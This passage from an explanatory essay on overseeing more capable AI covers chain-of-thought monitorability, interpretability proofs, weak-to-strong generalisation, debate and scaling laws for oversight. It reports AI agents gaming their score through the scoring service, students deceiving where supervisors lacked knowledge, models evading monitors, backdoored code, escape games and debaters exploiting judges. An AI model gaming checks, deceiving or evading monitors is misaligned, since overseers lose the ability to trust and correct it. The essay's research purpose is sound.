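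These experiments measure what Astra can hide when told to misbehave. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is good news, but some of the evidence depends on monitors, and a model that is better at avoiding a monitor would also receive fewer flags. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower even for monitors that see the full context. The AI Security Institute did not have time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent, and makes no claim about its monitorability overall.

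There is better evidence that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it software tasks along with secret mathematics problems to solve without the monitor noticing. The problems were hard enough to require a chain of thought. Astra could solve them while doing the other work, but a monitor with access to the full record always noticed. So if a harmful plan needs as much thought as one of these problems, the overseer will probably see signs of it.

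The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down is growing. By the institute's measure, it grew more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. An overseer who relies on the chain of thought has to work out, for each new model, which harmful acts the model still can't carry out without writing down its reasoning, and that list gets shorter as models become more capable. Of these summaries, the chain of thought is the one whose quality depends most directly on the capability gap.

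The overseer may also be unable to read the original reasoning, because companies often show outsiders only a summary. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing. The institute found that Astra's reasoning itself was usually understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than its predecessors used.

Developers' design choices can make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it. They did not necessarily think that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo,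 a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, called for an industry standard on monitorability, arguing that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

None of these summaries comes with a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) try to provide one by turning an explanation of a network into a proof of how accurate the network is.

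"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers trained to read a list of K numbers and output the largest. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. For lists of twenty, it would take about 10³⁶, which is infeasible.

An explanation can shorten the work. Suppose the network pays most attention to the largest number in the list and copies that number to its output. A prover can then calculate how strongly the network favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and how far the other numbers in the list could distort the output in the worst case. If that distortion is too small to change the answer for a certain group of lists, she has proved that the network is right about all of them without running it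 on any.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method. A verifier program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, this minimum will be low but still correct. The method's advantage over the other summaries is that the overseer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the explanation, so even an AI system more capable than the overseer could write it.

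Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs. They also found that they could grade an explanation by how much accuracy it let them prove, which doesn't depend on anyone feeling that they understand the network. When an explanation leaves out part of the mechanism, the prover has to assume the worst about that part, so they can prove less accuracy.

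The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small differences between the explanation and the real network that follow no pattern. Suppose a hundred of these errors could each shift the result by 0.01 in either direction. In practice they would mostly cancel out, and the total shift would be about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result the same way, by a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of the typical case, which would give up the guarantee against an adversary.

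Their networks had a single layer and none of the MLP layers that Ameisen and colleagues had to replace in Claude. Even so, the researchers could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies to its output after it attends to a number.

The guarantee also covers only accuracy. If a proof showed that one of these networks gives the right answer on 99.9 per cent of the 16.8 million lists, the network could still be wrong on nearly 17,000 of them, and someone who wanted to hide a password in it would need only one of those lists.

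## Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor

An overseer who can neither simulate a system nor summarise it well may still be able to train it. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better, without working out how the network produces them. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, many of people's judgements of it will be wrong, and the overseer has to hope that the model learns what they meant instead of copying their mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor.

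Nobody could test this on superhuman models in 2023, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model to stand in for the human and a much larger one to stand in for the superhuman system.

### The supervisor, the student and the ceiling

For each task, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on the right answers. This is the weak supervisor, and its answers to a fresh set of questions are the weak labels.
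2. They trained a large model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

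If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 78 per cent, PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR can be high even when the improvement is tiny. With the same ceiling, a student that reaches 89.2 per cent under a supervisor at 88 per cent also scores 0.6.

The training rewards the student, a large model, for agreeing with the supervisor, mistakes included. PGR can still be above zero because the student has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the model's abilities the overseer wants, rather than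 teach it anything new. Researchers call this elicitation.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and chat preferences

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Results differed greatly between tasks.

On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of reviews, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak. The largest students often recovered more than half, and the share recovered rose with the size of the student.

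In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best move in a position. PGR could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. This trend is a concern for overseers because it means supervision gets less effective as the capability gap grows.

The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real oversight. It also gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

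Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures by adding an auxiliary confidence loss. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty that ordinarily grows as the student departs from the supervisor's labels. The auxiliary term also rewards the student for confident predictions of its own, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but it made small students slightly worse.

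Chess required a different remedy, bootstrapping, in which the small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains a larger one still. Bootstrapping barely helped on language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points when the student first learned to reproduce the chatbot conversations, without being told which answers people had preferred. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept because none worked on every type of task.

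The confidence loss is also risky for an overseer because it strengthens whatever answers the student already tends to give. It helps only if those answers are mostly right and address the question the overseer meant to ask.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a shop sells cable at £10 a metre. A supervisor who doesn't know the price guesses that 1, 2 and 3 metres cost £15, £17 and £35. The student doesn't know the price either, but it has learned elsewhere that cost is proportional to length. The price per metre that best fits the three guesses is £11, so the student predicts £11, £22 and £33. All three predictions are closer to the true costs than the guesses it learned from.

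Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large the improvement must be in cases like this. They measure error by squaring the differences and averaging them, but totals will do here. The supervisor's total error is 25 + 9 + 25 = 59, and the student's is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The student's disagreement with the supervisor, which they call the misfit, is 16 + 25 + 4 = 45, exactly the difference between the two. In general, their theorem states that

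student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof is geometric. Training moves the student as close to the supervisor's labels as it can get. If the student can also reach the truth, the lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows much as in Pythagoras' theorem.

This would be very useful to an overseer, because she can measure the misfit without knowing any right answers. But the theorem assumes that the task is to predict a number and that error is measured as squared error. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them is also one it can learn. This holds if training adjusts only the network's linear last layer. The correct function must be in that set, and training must find the best possible fit to the labels. Charikar and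 colleagues also prove a weaker version for cases where the number of labels is limited and the student can only closely approximate the correct function. In their experiments, which included predicting properties of molecules such as solubility, the gain closely matched the misfit.

Burns and colleagues mostly used classification tasks, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classification and partly relaxed its convexity requirement.

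The assumption that matters most for oversight is that the student can represent the right answer. Charikar and colleagues also had a good model supervise a poor one, and the misfit then measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. So when a system disagrees with its overseer, she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it is correcting her mistakes or making its own.

In the cable example, the student gains nothing if the supervisor's mistake follows the kind of rule the student is set up to fit. If she wrongly thinks that cable costs £12 a metre, her labels are £12, £24 and £36. These are proportional to length, as the student's own rule is, so the misfit is zero and the student learns her mistake in full.

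### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues showed how much the pattern of mistakes matters by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When the errors were random, the student could do far better than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors were ones the student could reproduce perfectly, it did little better than the supervisor.

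They then made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each question, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The supervisor's accuracy and the student's ability had not changed, but the student now had an easier way to match the labels than doing the task.

The ordinary experiments also showed signs of imitation. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling with large gaps, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

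Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. A large model has had little reason to learn how GPT-2 goes wrong, whereas future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human judgements might learn to answer as a person would, which would hide most of what it can do.

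Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding examples labelled by the teacher eventually eliminated the gain, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and recommends using accurate supervisors and not training the student for too long. But accuracy alone isn't enough for choosing a supervisor, as the random errors showed. The subtitle of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors "by what the student inherits".

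### When supervisor and student share blind spots

A supervisor can't help a student much with questions that both get wrong in the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how often this happens.

The measure has to allow for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. If their results in fact match on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favoured and how confident it was.

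Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The more similar the supervisor was to the untrained student, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and it fell to −0.35 after correcting for them. Goel and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove similarity causes the smaller gain, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

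They also found that elicitation doesn't explain the whole gain. On questions the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. It must have learned those answers from the supervisor. The ceiling model's score is therefore not a limit, and a PGR of 1 would not mean the student had learned everything it could.

The "weak" supervisor was smaller than the student but started out better at the task, because it had already trained on right answers. On average, the supervisor's accuracy was 79.2 per cent, and the student's was 75.1 per cent before training. Training on the supervisor's labels raised the student to 82.5 per cent, against a ceiling of 86.3 per cent, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. A supervisor with this advantage may be realistic when the task is to judge what a person wants, since people usually know that better than a model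 does. It is less realistic when the task is to judge whether a complicated plan is safe.

The trend across models is less favourable to oversight. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a larger Llama model on 67 per cent, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not continue. If it does, a company that replaces its human supervisors with several AI models will get fewer independent checks than the number of models suggests.

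### Replications and wider gaps

EleutherAI, a non-profit group that studies open models, repeated the basic experiment using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. It found consistent weak-to-strong generalisation across 21 language datasets. Most of its attempts to improve on the basic method failed, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of a consistent benefit. The original effect therefore also occurs in models other than OpenAI's, though both sets of experiments used similar questions.

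Overseers will also need systems to generalise from problems that people can judge to harder ones that people can't. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on others. Training helped less as the gap between the two levels widened. The easy labels in this study were correct, so this obstacle is separate from the supervisor's mistakes and adds to them.

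Weak teachers can also harm a student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller models as teachers during pretraining. The teachers improved an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on later tasks, but every one of them made it worse at predicting text like its training data. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that a student loses some of its general ability when it directly imitates a weaker model. It proposes using two weak models, one better than the other at the target skill. The student learns from the difference between them, so it learns the direction of improvement without dropping to the level of either.

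A simpler idea is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal state whether a label is correct, and gives the student only the labels predicted to be correct. Each student can then teach a larger one, and the gains accumulate with each step. This would be hard to do with human supervisors, because nobody can read their internal states in this way.

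### Letting AI systems look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

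Some of their methods are easy to follow. One, which reached a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for confident preferences that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. An overseer can check this consistency without knowing which answer is better or how the student decides.

The best method also worked on separate tests of checking mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's guesses before training were much worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's preferences well enough, and that a richer way of questioning it might do better.

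The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data, and used the scoring service to work out some of the right answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they could detect them because they had the answers and had chosen a problem with an objective score. The final score of 0.97 is probably still somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time.

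In a later report on automated alignment research, Anthropic (2026) cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that agents doing this research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because humans with flawed judgement miss their errors. Anthropic therefore chose problems it could score with an objective benchmark. That is sensible, but it leaves out the cases where overseers most need weak-to-strong methods.

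### Questions without an answer key

Nobody can calculate PGR for questions whose answers are unknown, because the supervisor's score and the ceiling are both measured against correct answers. Researchers can only approximate that situation, for instance by using human supervisors on a task where models are far better than people and the correct answers are on record.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used five human annotators as the weaker supervisor. They labelled only 60 per cent of the test examples correctly, and 53.8 per cent of the examples meant to show the model what to do. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so checking for contradictions would not have revealed the mistakes. A model prompted with these labels did not show its full ability. In this test, the paper's own method, which uses no human labels, came closer to bringing it out.

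But a method without human labels can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The researchers showed this by inventing a person who likes poems that mention the sun, then asking a model to pick the better of two poems without telling it about her taste. The method failed, as they had intended. This is a serious limit for control because an overseer may want something that is no more prominent in the model than that preference, such as respect for a particular company's rules about customer data. The overseer then has to provide labels, and the student may also learn the mistakes in them.

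### What the experiments say about control

Supporters can reasonably say that these results count against Nield's argument. A model at the level of GPT-2 neither simulates nor comprehends GPT-4, yet GPT-4 performed better than that model after training on its labels. Burns and colleagues hope to use the same method to elicit abilities that matter for control, such as judging whether code contains a security flaw or whether a statement is true. People could label the flaws they can see, and the student might then recognise others. OpenAI says, more modestly, that the experiment captures "some key difficulties" of aligning superhuman models and lets researchers start work on them now.

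One objection is that small models are poor stand-ins for people. The large models were trained on human writing that probably included questions much like those in the tests. Weak supervision may therefore only have had to elicit abilities they already had, whereas a superhuman skill may have no examples in human writing. Burns and colleagues raise this objection and offer a partial reply. They used an old image classifier to supervise a model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and still obtained a PGR of around 0.5. So elicitation can work on abilities that a model learned indirectly. But people recognise objects well, and on the harder task above, supervision by human annotators did more harm than good.

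Critics also point out that PGR measures average accuracy, while control may depend on rare cases. Suppose a student learns to detect dangerous code and reaches a PGR of 0.97. If a company then trains another AI system to write code that the detector approves, that system will tend to find whatever the detector still gets wrong. Burns and colleagues did not test their reward models by training another system against them. Their plan assumes either that the elicited abilities will withstand such training or that a small amount of it will be enough.

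The most troubling possibility is that a student behaves well only where its supervisor can judge it. The supervisor's correct labels fit both "do what is safe" and "do what the supervisor will think is safe", while its mistaken labels favour the second rule. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looked for such behaviour by comparing how students acted in areas their supervisors knew about with how they acted elsewhere. Students usually became less harmful than their supervisors overall, but they also showed what the paper calls deception in areas the supervisor didn't know, and more of it as the gap between the models grew. That word may be too strong, since the researchers acknowledge that in some of their tests, mistakes in the supervisor's labels could have produced the same pattern without any tendency to deceive.

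Burns and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. Their plan assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals and so no motive to mislead its supervisor. It also assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. If a model did have such a motive and could recognise when it was being tested, a high PGR would be weak evidence of how it behaved outside the test.

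Even in the successful experiments, the researchers could tell that the student had become more accurate than its weak supervisor only because they had the correct answers. A human overseer in the supervisor's place would not have those answers. If the system disagreed with her on, say, a fifth of all questions, she would still have to decide whether to trust its answers or her own.

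## Checking the output of a stronger system

An overseer who disagrees with a stronger system may be able to settle the disagreement by checking the system's answer, which is often much easier than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can confirm that a completed grid is right, even if they could never have completed it themselves and know nothing about who did. If overseers could check everything that matters about a system's work this way, they would have to understand the task but not the system, and the first premise of Nield's argument would be false.

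### Checking a product without calculating it

Suppose a system multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports that the product is C. Each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each of the million numbers in the true product is a sum of 1,000 products, so the standard method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with much less computation.

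The overseer tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results as a list, r, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result. She also multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, she gets the same list both ways, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, and she does it three times, so one round takes three million.

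A wrong C has at most an even chance of passing each round. Suppose a row should be 1, 3 but the system reports 2, 2. If both coins land heads, the overseer in effect compares 1 + 3 with 2 + 2 and misses the mistake. If only the first lands heads, she compares 1 with 2 and finds it. In a larger table, turning over the coin for a wrong number's column changes the difference between her two lists by the size of the mistake, whatever the other coins show, so the lists can't match for both heads and tails.

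Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, or 6 per cent of a billion. A wrong answer passes all of them with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a faulty calculator, provided that the system can't predict the coin tosses when it reports C. A system that could predict them could choose mistakes that cancel out, as in the tiny example. The limit also holds for each wrong answer separately, unlike a guard's error rate averaged over many programs, so an attacker can't find a wrong answer that passes the check more often than the limit allows.

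### Questioning a more powerful prover

Some claims have no short proof that an overseer could check, but she may still be able to test them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that she doesn't trust and that may have unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince her of any true claim, and any prover must have at most a small probability of convincing her of a false one.

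Suppose a wine merchant claims that two wines are different, but they taste the same to the overseer. She tosses a coin to choose one, pours a glass where he can't see, and asks him which it is. If the wines are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he manages it, she has excellent evidence of a difference that she can't taste herself.

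Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs work for every problem in a large class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question, however long it takes. Many of these problems are probably far too hard for the verifier to solve alone.

The method turns the whole computation into algebra, so somebody must be able to write every step as a formula. Nobody can do this for human judgement. If an AI system drafts a contract, for instance, only people can decide whether each passage is acceptable, and they can't write a formula for how they decide. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives answers but not the steps behind them. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult any such black box. *How to Avoid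 Debate* (2026) explains that the PSPACE result for a single prover does not relativize, but that a matching result for two competing provers does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved the two-prover result in 2018, in the paper that proposed debate as a way to oversee AI.

An alternative uses a single prover and relies on people's ability to reset an AI model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies proofs in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation.

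### How debate narrows a disagreement

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a less capable judge. Suppose one claims that a program prints 7 after a million steps, and the other denies it. The first states what the program's memory contained after half a million steps, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which a person can check by hand.

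*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. One system writes a large change to a company's software and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and after several exchanges the answer depends on which version of a library the company has installed. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the code. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a judge's effort by how much of the debate transcript they must read, and concludes that they need to read very little even for complex tasks.

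All this assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Let x be the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the range contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The opponent knows this but can't tell which one, so it will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

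In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it, but this requires much of the work that debate was meant to save.

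Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. A prover, Alice, divides her argument into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer. Alice is rewarded for correctly saying whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low.

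In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and add that one of them must be false. Alice knows no more than he does about where the factor is, so she can't expect to gain by challenging any of his figures. Bob's estimates already contradict her conclusion that x is prime, so he doesn't have to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if she can correctly answer every smaller claim in her argument and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

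Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps is far more fragile. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one step is wrong can be as high as 100%, so ρ is 1,000.

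If Alice's only arguments are unstable, the method rejects them even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but no less safe. The theorem's other limits should worry an overseer more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good enough Bob exists, but their method of constructing him requires knowing the right answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds him. Their upper bound on the size of his calculation also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round. And they guarantee only that the rewards favour correct answers on average, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in some debates.

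Even a careful proof in this field can be wrong. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three of the six authors found and corrected the error.

### Debates before real judges

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the judge's position.

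In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests.

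Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see all the information the debaters have. One model wrote and defended a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In one of these three pairings, the judge could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 per cent.

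In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's comments without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The gains from debate came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is what a cautious overseer wants. But the critics were free to give their own assessments, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges would cope with a critic that lied.

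People seem to benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

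These judges ended up only a little better than chance, which would be 50 per cent. Weighted voting among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall may have been due to chance. How well AI judges perform matters because companies will want to use them wherever a system makes too many decisions for people to review.

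Judges' accuracy also varies with the case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 72 per cent of the time about one story and 29 per cent about another. Debate may not be the best format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse with stronger judges.

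Developers could also use debate to train models, by rewarding whichever side convinces the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this led to less reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) than standard training on an AI judge's feedback. But Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

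### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system improves. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They gave every model an Elo rating for each role and compared that rating with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

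From these results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's. In chess, that gap gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.09. The estimates allow the overseer to work through a chain of models, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer, and every check has to succeed.

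| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malfunction | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

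Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks far better than the rest only because its estimated success rate levels off at about 50 per cent, which a judge could achieve by guessing.

The games differed in who gained more from being more capable. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained much more than the overseers, but they did so by writing more backdoors that worked, not by hiding them better. Engels and colleagues conclude that overseers should look for tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the opponent. For example, a company might accept code only in short pieces that each do one simple thing.

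These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. They come from straight lines fitted to the results of models available by early 2025, which researchers had told to misbehave, and they are calculated as if the links in a chain were independent. In Wargames, a third model decided what happened in the story, including whether the AI escaped. The estimates are still evidence against the hope that a chain of overseers will keep up automatically, because the success rate was below 15 per cent in three of the four games even with the best number of links.

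### Judges who can be persuaded

A judge might fail because the system is persuasive, even if she could have checked its claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, had prepared, and could win cash prizes. In a later study, AI systems increased donations to a charity by over three times as much as professional canvassers did, relative to a conversation about something else.

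The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

More worryingly for oversight, listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An overseer who relies on her impression of an argument could therefore reward a system for making more claims, true or not.

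These listeners were not acting as judges, however. They were discussing policies on which people reasonably disagree, nobody had asked them to look for errors, and they heard only one side. In a debate, the opponent can write just as fast. Khan and colleagues' result also suggests that a judge can benefit when both sides are persuasive, presumably because a true answer is easier to defend. An overseer can reduce the advantage of writing more by limiting the length of each turn, as Carro and colleagues did with a limit of 100 words. She can also check a few claims herself instead of weighing all of them. Both remedies have drawbacks, since some true arguments are long and some important claims take days to check.

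### Harm that is not in the output

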